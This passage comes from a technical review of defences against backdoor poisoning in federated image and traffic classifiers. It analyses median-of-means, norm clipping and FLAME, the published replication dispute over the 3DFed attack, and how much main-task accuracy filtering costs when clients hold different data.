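Median-of-means divides the clients into groups, averages within each group, and takes a median of the group averages. The averaging reduces noise from honest clients before the median discards anything. Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, used the geometric median for the last step. They proved that the method tolerates almost half of the clients being malicious, with an error at most $\sqrt f$ times the best possible without any attack, or twice the best possible with four malicious clients. Like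 Yin and colleagues, they assume a bowl-shaped loss and IID data, and that the server is given $f$.

The server needs more than $2f$ groups, because each of the $f$ malicious clients can corrupt a different group. Twenty clients with four attackers could form ten pairs, of which at least six are clean. A poisoned client in a pair contributes half of its backdoor part, 0.15 instead of 0.3, but up to four groups in ten contain an attacker, compared with four clients in 20. The two changes cancel, and for small shifts the result again moves by about 0.06.

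Fenaux and colleagues tested a version that forms random groups separately for each layer of the network and takes the median of each coordinate. On CIFAR-10, it withstood one malicious client among 20. With two, the attack success rate reached 99.8% while main-task accuracy was 83.5%. Repeating the random grouping ten times and averaging the results made no meaningful difference. The poisoned updates were much longer than honest ones, so the affected groups landed at the extremes in most coordinates. The median discarded those extremes but still moved slightly towards them, as it does in the worked example, and these shifts added up across the network. The attacker in this test saw every honest update before sending its own.

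### Norm clipping on its own

Clipping doesn't sort or compare anything. The server picks a bound $M$ and shrinks any longer update to that length:

$$\text{clip}_M(\Delta_k)=\Delta_k\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{M}{\|\Delta_k\|}\right).$$

The direction stays the same and shorter updates pass unchanged. If the server then averages $n$ updates, $f$ malicious clients can together shift the model by at most $fM/n$ per round. This bound holds for any number of malicious clients and any data, unlike the guarantees for the median or Krum. The rule also suits encrypted protocols, since a client can prove that its update is short enough without revealing it.

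Sun, Kairouz and colleagues tested clipping, which scales down any update longer than a set bound, in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019). They used EMNIST, a set of handwritten digits from 3,383 people. The backdoor made the model read 7s in certain people's handwriting as 1s, and honest clients could hold correctly labelled copies of those images. The server picked 30 clients per round, one of them malicious, and the attacker knew the bound. In most rounds, 90% of the honest updates were shorter than 2. A bound of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy, but a bound of 5 did not stop it.

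With 30 clients, these bounds let the attacker move the model by 0.10 and 0.17 per round. The backdoor worked under only one of them, although they differ by less than a factor of two, and Sun and colleagues give no method for choosing the bound. They also found that attacks weakened considerably when the attacker controlled less than 1% of the clients.

*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports a similar success on CIFAR-10, where a bound of 10 cut the backdoor's accuracy from 90% to 26% without affecting the main task. This bound isn't comparable to the bound of 3 on EMNIST, because the length of an honest update depends on the network, the learning rate and the number of local training steps.

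Clipping can't stop an attacker who stays within the bound. The bound has to be large enough for honest updates, so a poisoned update of ordinary length keeps its full size. Fenaux and colleagues found that one malicious client in 20 could reach an attack success rate of 90.5% on CIFAR-10 by sending an update exactly as long as the bound in each round. They report the same weakness for every bound that still allowed the model to train well.

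### Enlarged updates in one round, ordinary updates in many

The trimmed mean and median work best against single-shot attacks. In Dao and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 99.4% under FedAvg, 49.8% with the median, 23.3% with RFA, 0.8% with the trimmed mean and 0.0% with clipping. All four defenses limit how far one round can move the model, and later honest training weakens whatever backdoor remains. The differences between them suggest that the limit isn't always tight enough, and a coordinate-wise median can be shifted to one side in every weight at once.

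When the attacker instead sends updates of ordinary size over many rounds, the server has little to cut. The shift of 0.06 honest deviations per round is nearly the same under the trimmed mean, the geometric median and plain averaging, and it accumulates in the same way. In Dao and colleagues' multi-shot tests with a fixed patch, the attack success rate was higher under the trimmed mean than under FedAvg.

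RFA also did worse than no defence in Wang and colleagues' edge-case experiment on CIFAR-10. The attack success rate was 85.3% with RFA and 71.7% with FedAvg, at almost the same main-task accuracy. One plausible reason is that RFA's geometric median gives less weight to distant updates, many of which are honest when the data are non-IID. A poisoned update closer to the centre than those honest ones then counts for more than it would in a plain average.

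## FLAME, which clusters by angle, clips to the median length and adds noise

If a server only clips updates, someone has to choose the bound, and a poisoned update within it keeps its full size. FLAME, Nguyen and colleagues' defence, calculates the bound from each round's updates, filters the updates before clipping them and adds random noise afterwards.

Nguyen and colleagues match each step to one of three types of poisoned model. The filter targets models that point in an unusual direction, the clipping targets updates that are too long, and the noise targets models that resemble honest ones in both direction and length. Camouflaged updates belong to the last type, but the noise level chosen for images is far too low to cancel the shift that a few malicious clients can cause.

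### One round of FLAME

Let $G$ be the shared model that the server sends out and $W_i$ the complete model that client $i$ sends back, so that the client update is $\Delta_i = W_i - G$. The server then does the following:

1. It computes the cosine distance between every pair of models,
$$c_{ij} = 1-\frac{\langle W_i, W_j\rangle}{\|W_i\|\,\|W_j\|} .$$
2. It groups the models by these distances and keeps one group containing more than half of them. The others play no part in the average.
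3. It measures the length of each update, $e_i=\|W_i-G\|$, and takes the median length $S$ over all $n$ clients, including the ones it has just rejected.
4. It shrinks each accepted update that is longer than $S$ to length $S$.
5. It averages the $L$ accepted updates, adds the result to $G$, and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma=\lambda S$ to every weight.

As one formula, with $A$ for the set of accepted clients,

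$$G_{\text{new}} = G+\frac1L\sum_{i\in A}\Delta_i\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{S}{e_i}\right)+\mathcal N(0,\lambda^2S^2) .$$

The grouping in step 2 uses HDBSCAN, a clustering method that looks for dense groups of points and treats the rest as outliers. The server links the two closest models, then the next closest pair, and so on, so groups grow and merge. FLAME requires a group to have at least $n/2+1$ members. Among the groups that reach this size, the server keeps the one with the most even density.

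Nguyen and colleagues chose this rule because earlier filters divided the models into two groups and rejected the smaller one, which discards honest models even when nobody is attacking. An attacker can also send some wildly different models to form the second group, so that the backdoored ones are grouped with the honest majority. HDBSCAN can treat each odd model as a separate outlier, however many kinds there are.

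But in HDBSCAN, as FLAME configures it, a model joins a group as soon as it is close to any one member, so a series of intermediate models can connect poisoned models to honest ones. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on network-traffic data, where 80 of the 200 clients were malicious and their models filled the gap between the two groups. The filter accepted about 120 models, including all 80 malicious ones, so it rejected about 80 of the 120 honest ones. The attack success rate was 100% with the filter alone and 0% with clipping and noise as well.

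The median in step 3 has an advantage over a fixed clipping bound because honest updates shrink as training converges, and $S$ shrinks with them. On the traffic data, a fixed bound of 0.5 stopped the backdoor but reduced main-task accuracy to 0%, while a bound of 10 let stronger attacks through. As long as most clients are honest, $S$ lies between the lengths of the shortest and longest honest updates.

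An attacker can still influence $S$ from within that range. If four of 20 clients are malicious and send the shortest updates, $S$ falls between the sixth and seventh shortest of the 16 honest updates. Clipping then shortens ten honest updates and none of the poisoned ones. Wan and colleagues found that 3DFed updates could be shorter than honest ones.

### Angles between models or between updates

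The algorithm as printed compares whole models, but the surrounding text describes angles between updates. Nguyen and colleagues argue that enlarging an update doesn't help an attacker affect the clustering because the angle stays the same. That is true of the angle between updates, but enlarging an update changes the angle between whole models.

Suppose that the shared model has length 50 and that two clients send updates of length 1, perpendicular to each other and to the shared model. The cosine distance between the updates is 1. Between the whole models it is

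$$1-\frac{2500}{2501}\approx 0.0004,$$

because both models consist almost entirely of the same $G$. In general, for short updates perpendicular to $G$,

$$c_{ij}\approx\frac{\|\Delta_i-\Delta_j\|^2}{2\,\|G\|^2} .$$

Comparing the angles between whole models is therefore nearly the same as comparing the squared distances between updates, as Krum does. The small size of the numbers doesn't matter much, since clustering depends on which distances are larger than others. The following table compares an honest update of length 1 with four others.

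| The other update | Cosine distance between models | Cosine distance between updates |
|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular, length 1 | 0.0004 | 1 |
| Perpendicular, length 10 | 0.0196 | 1 |
| Same direction, length 10 | 0.0157 | 0 |
| Perpendicular, length 0.5 | 0.00025 | 1 |

The two versions catch different attacks. A filter on whole models will usually reject a greatly enlarged update, even one that points in an ordinary direction. A filter on updates ignores length and leaves it to the clipping step. Short updates have an advantage under the first version, as they do under Krum, because they are closer to the others. Being short could therefore help the 3DFed updates under the first version but not the second.

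Published implementations of FLAME differ in how they compute cosine distances. *FLAIRS* (Li, Rieger and colleagues, 2023), which shares three authors with the original paper, implements FLAME on a reprogrammable chip. It first subtracts the shared model from each client's model, then computes cosine distances between the differences. Two experiments reporting results for "FLAME" may therefore have used quite different filters.

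FLAME also has an encrypted version, in which two servers process the models but neither can read them. To save computation, Nguyen and colleagues replaced HDBSCAN in this version with the simpler DBSCAN. In their CIFAR-10 test, the encrypted version filtered out every poisoned model, while the standard version let some through. They present this as evidence that the substitution does no harm, but it also suggests that the filter's success depends on the details of the clustering.

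The standard version of FLAME is fast. Wan and colleagues measured 3.9 seconds per round for a ResNet-18 and 20 clients, compared with 2.1 seconds for FedAvg and 28.9 for Multi-Krum. Encryption makes it much slower. Li and colleagues report that aggregating 50 CIFAR-10 models takes 2.6 seconds without encryption and 766 seconds with it. Their chip takes about 1.5 seconds and hides the models from the server's operator, but clients have to trust the chip.

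### How strong the noise is

For images, Nguyen and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.001, so the noise has a standard deviation of $0.001S$ in each weight. Because the noise is independent across weights, it has the same standard deviation along any single direction, including the one in which the backdoor moves the model.

Suppose four of 20 clients send poisoned updates of length $S$ that all point in the backdoor's direction. If the server averages all 20 updates, the poisoned ones move the model by $0.2S$, which is 200 times the noise. Camouflaged updates point mostly in the directions that the clients' ordinary images produce, and in the running example their backdoor part is only 0.3 times as long as the honest deviation. If that deviation is about $S$ long, the backdoor part still moves the model by 60 times the noise. This shift is larger if the filter has rejected honest clients, because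 the poisoned updates then make up more of the average.

| Movement along the backdoor's direction in one round | All 20 averaged | 11 averaged, including all four poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | $0.001S$ | $0.001S$ |
| Four camouflaged updates | $0.06S$ | $0.11S$ |
| Four updates entirely in the backdoor's direction | $0.2S$ | $0.36S$ |

Repeating the attack widens the gap. Over 100 rounds with a constant $S$, the noise adds up to about $0.01S$ in this direction, while the camouflaged updates add up to $6S$ if honest training doesn't counteract them.

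Across the 11 million weights of a ResNet-18, the noise forms a vector of length $3.3S$, more than three times as long as the median update. It points in a random direction, so it hardly opposes the backdoor, but it slightly disturbs everything the model has learned. A backdoor that depends on finely balanced weights could break before the ordinary classes do. Nguyen and colleagues found that a higher $\lambda$ lowered both the attack success rate and main-task accuracy, as a general disturbance would.

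FLAME's experiments don't show that the noise stops camouflaged updates on images. Nguyen and colleagues credit the noise with reducing the attack success rate from 100% to 0% in the network traffic experiment with 80 malicious clients. But they turned on clipping and noise together, and the noise factor $\lambda$ was 0.01, ten times the value for images.

Another experiment, also on traffic data, varied the noise with 40 of 100 clients malicious.

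| Standard deviation of the noise | Noise only: ASR / accuracy | Filter and noise | Filter, clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 80.5% | 0% / 100% |
| 0.08 | 3.5% / 66.7% | 0% / 66.7% | 0% / 100% |
| 0.10 | 0% / 54.2% | 0% / 66.1% | 0% / 87.6% |

Without filtering and clipping, removing the backdoor takes so much noise that the model becomes nearly useless. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these two steps reduce the noise a server needs. The data are consistent with this, but also with the server needing no noise after filtering, since there is no run with zero noise.

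### What remains of the proof

FLAME's noise formula comes from differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that a procedure's output reveals little about any single record in its data. A random procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ in one record and any set $O$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D_1)\in O]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D_2)\in O]+\delta .$$

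Nguyen and colleagues apply differential privacy to backdoors. Suppose that training on clean data produces a backdoored model once in a million runs. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.0013$, training on the poisoned data can produce one in at most 0.13% of runs. So a procedure with a small enough $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ protects against backdoors.

They set the noise level by

$$\lambda=\frac1\varepsilon\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

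and use $\varepsilon=3705$ for images. With $\lambda=0.001$, the formula then gives $\delta\approx0.0013$. The factor $e^{3705}$ is a number with 1,610 digits. Multiplying one in a million by it gives a limit far above 100%, and no probability can exceed 100% anyway, so the guarantee rules out nothing.

The true $\varepsilon$ is higher still, because the formula is valid only for $\varepsilon$ below 1. Nguyen and colleagues use $S$ to approximate the sensitivity, which is the furthest that changing one record can move the output. With that sensitivity and a noise standard deviation of $0.001S$, an exact calculation gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 500,000 for the same $\delta$. Even under the more generous assumption that the output is an average of 11 clipped updates, adding or removing one client's contribution can move it by about $0.09S$. That is 90 standard deviations of the noise, so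 the noise doesn't hide whether that client took part.

For a useful guarantee of $\varepsilon=1$, the formula gives $\lambda=3.7$, which means about 3,700 times as much noise in every weight as FLAME adds. That much noise would make any image classifier of this size useless.

The proof also has limits that a better choice of $\lambda$ wouldn't remove. One theorem states that poisoned models with unusual angles or large weights have a high sensitivity, so filtering them out or clipping them should reduce the noise a server needs. Nguyen and colleagues prove this only for linear models, whose output is the inner product of the weights and the input. They acknowledge that nobody has formally proved this kind of protection for deep networks, even when all the data are in one place, and they support the extension with the traffic experiment above.

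### Eleven updates out of twenty

FLAME's filter must keep a majority of the models, at least $n/2+1$, which is 11 with 20 clients. In practice the server often keeps exactly this minimum, because the filter favors dense groups. The closest models join a group first, so a group of 11 tends to be denser than the larger groups that grow from it.

Wan and colleagues tested FLAME with 16 honest and four malicious clients in each round. Against model replacement and CerP, it rejected all four poisoned updates on every dataset. It also rejected five of the 16 honest updates (31.25%), leaving 11.

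If the server always keeps 11 of 20, the number of honest clients it rejects depends only on how many malicious ones it catches.

| Malicious clients, all of them caught | Honest clients rejected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 of 20 | 45% |
| 2 | 7 of 18 | 39% |
| 4 | 5 of 16 | 31% |
| 9 | 0 of 11 | 0% |

FLAME's filter discards the largest number of honest updates when there is no attack. The share discarded can be lower than the minimum cluster size implies, because two groups of models sometimes merge into one much larger cluster. *FL-CLEANER* (2025), a defence that also clusters clients, rejects fewer than 1% of them when there is no attack. The paper criticises FLAME and another filter, FLDetector, for blocking too many honest clients.

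A filter with a quota of rejections does more harm when it misses the malicious clients, because it rejects honest ones in their place. Wan and colleagues ran 3DFed against FLAME on CIFAR-10 with several values of alpha (a smaller alpha means clients' data differ more).

| Alpha | Poisoned updates rejected | Honest updates rejected | Updates kept, of 20 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
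| 0.2 | 0% | 56.25% | 11 | 97.2% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56.25% | 11 | 96.7% |
| 0.9 | 2.5% | 55.63% | 11 | 97.5% |
| 10 | 100% | 31.25% | 11 | 9.7% |

At an alpha of 0.2 or 0.5, the server kept all four poisoned updates but only seven of the 16 honest ones. Poisoned updates then made up 36% of the average, compared with 20% under FedAvg, so the filter helped the attacker. Nguyen and colleagues criticise other defences for raising the poisoned share in the same way, by rejecting many honest updates.

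FLAME succeeded at an alpha of 10, where clients have nearly the same data, with an attack success rate of 9.7%, which is chance level. Honest models are then close to one another, so a poisoned model is easier to recognise as an outlier. The filter checks only whether a model belongs to the densest majority, not whether it is poisoned. When honest clients are widely spread out, a camouflaged update can belong to that majority more easily than many honest ones.

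The result also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, FLAME caught every 3DFed update at an alpha of 0.9 and kept the attack success rate at 1%, while Multi-Krum failed completely. Wan and colleagues don't explain the difference. The attack may have needed larger changes to the model on this dataset, or the honest models may have been less spread out relative to the poisoned ones.

### The original results

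FLAME looked much better than this when Nguyen and colleagues published it in 2022. Their main image experiments simulated 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, training a small ResNet-18 with 2.7 million weights on CIFAR-10. They took each attack's settings from the paper that introduced it.

| Attack | ASR without defence | ASR with FLAME | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
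| Constrain-and-scale | 81.9% | 0% | 89.8% | 91.9% |
| Distributed triggers | 93.8% | 3.2% | 57.4% | 76.2% |
| Edge cases | 42.8% | 4.0% | 84.3% | 79.3% |
| PGD | 56.1% | 0.5% | 68.8% | 65.1% |

Constrain-and-scale is a form of model replacement that also tries to evade anomaly detectors, and PGD keeps the poisoned model within a fixed distance of the shared one. FLAME stopped or nearly stopped both of these attacks, as well as the edge-case and distributed-trigger attacks. Compared with no defence, accuracy fell by 5.0 points under the edge-case attack and 3.7 under PGD, but rose by 2.1 points under constrain-and-scale and 18.8 under distributed triggers.

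FLAME also did better than other defenses against constrain-and-scale. Krum and FoolsGold left the attack success rate at 100%. Taking the median of each coordinate stopped the backdoor but reduced accuracy to 50.1%, and clipping and noise without a filter reduced it to 78.9%. Accuracy was 91.9% with FLAME, compared with 92.2% without an attack. Nguyen and colleagues also reported that FLAME stopped all 90 of the different image backdoors they tried.

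The filter caught fewer poisoned models than these results suggest. Nguyen and colleagues report a true positive rate of 23.8% and a true negative rate of 86.2% for constrain-and-scale on CIFAR-10. Their definitions differ from those in most other papers: the true positive rate is the share of rejected models that are poisoned, and the true negative rate is the share of accepted models that are honest. So about three in four rejected models were honest, and about 14% of accepted models were poisoned. Since 20% of clients were malicious, the filter reduced the poisoned share by only about a third.

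Nguyen and colleagues credit the noise with removing the rest of the backdoor. At $\lambda=0.001$, clipping seems a more likely explanation, because constrain-and-scale relies on enlarged updates and clipping to the median length removes the enlargement. This also fits their tests in which each client's images came mostly from one class. The filter no longer detected the poisoned models, yet the attack success rate stayed at 0%.

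If an attacker keeps updates below the median length, clipping doesn't change them. The CerP and 3DFed attacks appeared in 2023, after the FLAME paper, so Nguyen and colleagues couldn't have tested them. They did test three ways an attacker might adapt to FLAME: planting several backdoors at once, filling the gap between poisoned and honest models, and adding noise to poisoned models. All three tests used network traffic data, where the backdoors and models are quite different from those in image classification.

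### The reply to 3DFed

The 3DFed paper reported attack success rates of 96% to almost 100% against FLAME on three image datasets. Nguyen and colleagues responded in a 2023 extended version of the FLAME paper. They wrote that papers claiming to beat FLAME had misunderstood its design, and that the evaluations in those papers seemed incomplete, with "handpicked results chosen selectively".

Nguyen and colleagues were plainly right about one of their two complaints. *More is Better (Mostly)*, a paper about backdoors in networks that process graphs, had claimed that its attack could get past FLAME, but its experiments used only the clustering step, without the clipping or the noise. The researchers corrected the claim after Nguyen and colleagues contacted them.

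The complaint about 3DFed is harder to judge. Nguyen and colleagues argue that 3DFed was designed only to get past clipping and ignores clustering and noise. They add that an attacker is very unlikely to keep poisoned updates below a bound that changes every round while preserving the backdoor. Wan and colleagues' measurements contradict this, since the 3DFed updates they recorded were no longer than the honest ones and still produced a working backdoor. An attacker can also ignore the noise if it is 60 times weaker than the backdoor's shift. Even if 3DFed was not designed to evade clustering, its updates passed that step in Wan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests whenever the clients' data differed much.

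The best part of the reply is a replication. Nguyen and colleagues ran the 3DFed code with the published settings at least 50 times for each starting model, also tried starting models that had trained for longer, and reported averages.

| Dataset | Rounds of training before the attack | ASR in the 3DFed paper | Average ASR in the replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 200 | 99.89% | 53.9% |
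| CIFAR-10 | 400, 600 and 800 | not tested | 9.9% each |
| MNIST | 10 | 96% | 19.1% |
| MNIST | 20, 30 and 50 | not tested | 20.4%, 24.0%, 29.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 20 | 96% | 0.56% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 25, 30 and 40 | not tested | 0.55% each |

The Tiny-ImageNet results strongly support Nguyen and colleagues. That dataset has 200 classes, so a model without a backdoor would give the target label to about 0.5% of images. The CIFAR-10 results are also at chance level from round 400 onwards.

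At round 200 on CIFAR-10, the only starting point the two papers share for that dataset, the backdoor still worked on an average of 53.9% of triggered images. That average could hide very different runs. If some ended at 10% and others at 100%, the attack would have succeeded in about half of them, and an attacker needs only one success. Nguyen and colleagues say that the backdoor weakens as the model approaches convergence, but in their MNIST results the attack success rate rose from 19.1% to 29.2%, about three times chance, when the starting model had more training.

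The replication is good evidence that the 3DFed paper's results didn't hold in general, and that an attack can look much stronger against a half-trained model. It doesn't show that FLAME stops 3DFed. Wan and colleagues later measured attack success rates of 97.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.4% on MNIST with FLAME in place, in a test that guaranteed the attacker four places in every round. They were promoting their own defence, so they had a reason to make FLAME look weak, just as Nguyen and colleagues had a reason to make it look strong. But Wan and colleagues also reported rejection rates, which show how FLAME failed, and the replication didn't.

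Mistakes in how attack papers implement the defences they claim to beat can't explain every bad result for FLAME. *FedBAP* (2025), which proposes another defence, reports average attack success rates with FLAME running of 96.0% for a plain patch trigger, nearly 100% for A3FL and 100% for CerP, while ordinary accuracy stayed at about 91%. Some suspicion of attack papers' implementations is still reasonable, because Dao and colleagues found a mistake in the 3DFed code's version of DeepSight, a different defence, that made it much worse at detecting poisoned updates.

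## What filtering costs in ordinary accuracy

FLAME can reject nine of 20 honest clients in a round without any attackers, so it can lower main-task accuracy even when no one is attacking. Filtering lowers accuracy because the server discards some honest updates and alters the ones it keeps, and FLAME also adds random noise. All three effects tend to be larger when clients hold different classes of image. Published accuracy losses vary widely, from none to 13 points for FLAME on CIFAR-100 alone.

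### How each step loses accuracy

Throwing away updates makes the average noisier. In the running example, an honest update differs from the honest average by a random vector of length 1.0. If all clients have similar data, the noise in the average has length 0.22 when the server uses 20 updates and 0.30 when it uses the 11 that FLAME keeps. Krum applies a single update, so its noise has length 1.0. The extra noise mostly slows training, and the server can partly compensate by running more rounds. More rounds don't help if some clients hold images that nobody else has and the server rejects them every round.

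Clipping keeps every client but reduces the influence of those with long updates. Clients whose images the model still gets wrong usually have larger gradients, and so longer updates. A client whose update is three times as long as the bound keeps a third of its influence, while clients with common images keep all of theirs. The median and trimmed mean instead set each weight from the middle of the clients' sorted values, even when the few clients at one end have the data that best justifies changing it.

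FLAME scales its noise to the median length of the round's updates. Clients with only a few classes usually move further from the shared model while they train, which lengthens the updates and raises the noise.

### A class that only one client holds

Suppose that a server trains a ten-class classifier with 20 honest clients, each with the same number of images. Client 20 photographs nothing but deer, and nobody else has a picture of one. Consider the constant that the network's last layer adds to the score for "deer" on every image. With the usual loss, one gradient step on a client's images changes this weight in proportion to

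$$(\text{share of the client's images that show deer}) - (\text{average probability the model gives to ``deer''}).$$

An untrained model gives each class a probability of about 10%. Client 20 therefore sends 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and the other 19 clients each send −0.1.

FedAvg averages these to −0.05, so the weight falls at first. It stops falling when the average probability of "deer" reaches 5%, the true share of deer among all the images. Meanwhile, training on client 20's photographs adjusts the other weights to recognize deer.

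A trimmed mean with $f=1$ discards the 0.9 and one of the −0.1s, and outputs −0.1. The median is also −0.1. Both outputs stay negative however small the probability of "deer" gets, so the weight keeps falling until the model almost never predicts "deer". Krum would select one of the 19 similar updates, and FLAME would probably reject client 20 as an outlier, so in either case the deer photographs would have no influence on the model.

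If FedAvg labels 85% of every class correctly, a model that does equally well on nine classes but misses every deer scores 76.5%. Rejecting 5% of the clients has lowered accuracy by 8.5 points. On a dataset with 100 classes, missing one class would lower accuracy by less than one point, which is easy to mistake for random variation.

A higher $f$ removes more classes. With $f=4$, the trimmed mean discards the deer whenever four or fewer clients photograph them. If five clients do, one of their five values survives among the twelve that the server averages, so their share of the result falls from a quarter to a twelfth. The server can't make an exception for these clients because, like the birdwatchers in the earlier example, they can't be distinguished from attackers.

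### Accuracy without attackers

Dao and colleagues trained a model from scratch under each defence with no attackers and averaged its accuracy over the last 30 rounds.

| Rule | Accuracy | Difference from FedAvg |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 74.8% | |
| Norm clipping | 73.3% | −1.5 |
| FLAME | 72.6% | −2.2 |
| Multi-Krum, with the true $f$ | 72.5% | −2.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 70.8% | −4.0 |
| RFA (geometric median) | 68.9% | −5.9 |
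| Krum | 68.2% | −6.6 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 54.1% | −20.7 |

The results appear in an appendix about FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in 62 classes, but they are probably from CIFAR-10, which has ten. FoolsGold scored 10.2% in the same test, about what random guessing would score with ten classes, and FedAvg's 74.8% is close to the 74.0% that Dao and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 elsewhere.

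In this version of Multi-Krum, the server knows how many clients are malicious. Here the number is zero, so it averages all the updates exactly as FedAvg does, but its accuracy was still 2.3 points lower. Two runs can evidently differ by that much without any filtering, so the accuracy losses for clipping and FLAME in this table may not be real. FLAME rejected 39.3% of honest updates in rounds without attackers, nearly the 40% that its minimum cluster size allows with ten clients.

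The median's loss of 20.7 points is far too large to be chance, and the losses under Krum and RFA probably aren't chance either. Krum did even worse in older experiments. In a 2023 comparison without attackers, it reached 48.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the trimmed mean reached 63.6%. That gap is about 15 points, compared with 2.6 points here.

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and 500 training images for each, the evidence comes from runs with attackers, but some of these runs still show how filtering affects ordinary accuracy. When Wan and colleagues tested model replacement, Multi-Krum, FLAME and their own filter all rejected every poisoned update, so each model learned from honest clients alone. Multi-Krum and their own filter kept all 16 honest updates in a round and reached 79.3% and 79.5% accuracy. FLAME kept 11 and reached 79.6%, so discarding five honest updates in every round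 did not visibly reduce accuracy.

Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026), in *FedSurrogate*, found a very different cost. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with 20 clients, four of them malicious, and every client took part in every round. FLAME again caught all the poisoned updates and rejected about five of the 16 honest ones. Accuracy, averaged over three attacks, was 56.8%, compared with 69.8% under FedAvg. (FedAvg under attack is a fair reference, since backdoors hardly change accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it reached 90.3% under one of these attacks and 89.2% without attackers.)

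FLAME's clipping and noise are more likely causes of this loss than the excessive filtering that Abacha and colleagues mostly blame. When they gave all clients similar data, FLAME still lost 11.5 points on CIFAR-100, although every client had images of every class and no rejection could remove a class from training. The short training schedule may also have contributed, because a rule that slows learning has little time to catch up in 100 rounds.

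### When clients' data differ more

With a Dirichlet distribution over ten classes, lowering the parameter alpha concentrates each class in fewer clients, and the typical client's share of a class drops well below the 10% average.

| Alpha | Median client's share of images from a given class | Chance that a client has under 1% from that class |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.7% | almost 0 |
| 0.9 | 7.1% | 10% |
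| 0.5 | 5.2% | 23% |
| 0.2 | 1.4% | 47% |

The uneven spread of classes across clients probably explains much of the median's poor result. Dao and colleagues used an alpha of 0.5, so a few clients hold most of the images of each class and push the model strongly towards predicting that class. The coordinate-wise median follows the typical client, which has about half as many images of the class as the average client.

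Wan and colleagues varied alpha on CIFAR-10 while four of the 20 clients in each round used the 3DFed attack. At every alpha, their own filter rejected all the poisoned updates and no honest ones. The model's accuracy with this filter therefore shows how much harder the task itself becomes as alpha changes.

| Alpha | FedAvg | Multi-Krum | FLAME | Filter with no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.6% | 84.5% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
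| 0.9 | 84.4% | 84.1% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| 0.5 | 84.2% | 83.9% | 83.4% | 84.7% |
| 0.2 | 83.4% | 82.5% | 80.1% | 83.3% |

Ordinary accuracy was 2.0 points lower at an alpha of 0.2 than at 10 with the error-free filter, 5.2 points lower with FLAME, and 1.2 points lower with FedAvg. FLAME accepted nearly all the poisoned updates at every alpha except 10, which may explain some of its lost accuracy, but FedAvg accepted all of them and lost less.

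Multi-Krum behaved differently because it always drops four updates. Its false positive rate stayed between 21% and 25%, and it never caught more than 17.5% of the poisoned updates. The attack success rate was at least 96% at every alpha. FLAME worked when clients had similar data, but Multi-Krum still failed, so a low false positive rate under non-IID data is weak evidence that a filter is working.

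Abacha and colleagues tested defences on CIFAR-10, both with clients whose data was similar (IID) and with clients whose data differed more (an alpha of 0.5). The table averages the results over three attacks: a fixed patch, a patch split between clients, and Neurotoxin, which hides the backdoor in weights that honest clients rarely change. One of the defences, Snowball, clusters the updates and keeps only a few. Abacha and colleagues left out one of its stages to fit their short training runs.

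| Defence | Accuracy, IID | Accuracy, alpha 0.5 | ASR, IID | ASR, alpha 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 92.2% | 90.0% | 72.7% | 81.9% |
| FLAME | 88.6% | 83.3% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| FoolsGold | 91.0% | 86.3% | 0.5% | 25.9% |
| Xu and colleagues' filter | 91.0% | 87.6% | 0.3% | 60.7% |
| Snowball | 87.1% | 54.9% | 0.6% | 5.1% |

Snowball shows most clearly how rejecting honest updates lowers accuracy. At an alpha of 0.5, it rejected 87.6% of them, leaving two of the 16. The rate was almost identical on all four datasets in the study, so it looks like a fixed quota and probably applied to the IID runs as well. Snowball's accuracy was only 5 points below FedAvg's on IID data, where clients are similar enough for two to represent the other 14, but 35 points below at an alpha of 0.5.

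The filter Xu and colleagues based on directions and signs preserved accuracy better but failed to separate poisoned updates from honest ones. Against the fixed patch at an alpha of 0.5, it rejected honest updates more often than poisoned ones (40.3% versus 33.5%), and the backdoor worked on 87.8% of triggered images.

### Choosing how strict to be

Every defence so far has a setting that balances blocking poisoned updates against learning from honest ones. For the trimmed mean and Krum, it is $f$, the number of malicious clients to tolerate. Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, proved that a rule's worst-case error without any attackers grows with the number of malicious clients it can tolerate.

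The birdwatcher example shows why. When $f$ of the $n$ clients send $a$ for some weight and the rest send 0, a rule that tolerates any $f$ malicious clients must output 0. If all the clients are honest, the correct average is $fa/n$, so the output is wrong by that amount. Dividing this error by the root-mean-square spread of the clients' values gives

$$\frac{fa/n}{a\sqrt{f(n-f)}/n}=\sqrt{\frac{f}{n-f}} .$$

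With 20 clients, the error is 23% of the spread at $f=1$, 50% at $f=4$ and 82% at $f=8$. This error can occur in any round, even without an attacker. A lower $f$ reduces it but gives less protection when several malicious clients happen to be picked in the same round.

A tight clipping bound shortens more of the honest updates, while a loose one lets poisoned updates through at full size. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) found in *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* that a fixed bound improves robustness against some attacks but can be useless or even harmful in other cases.

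Noise poses the same problem: in Nguyen and colleagues' network-traffic test, enough noise to stop the backdoor by itself also ruined the model's accuracy.

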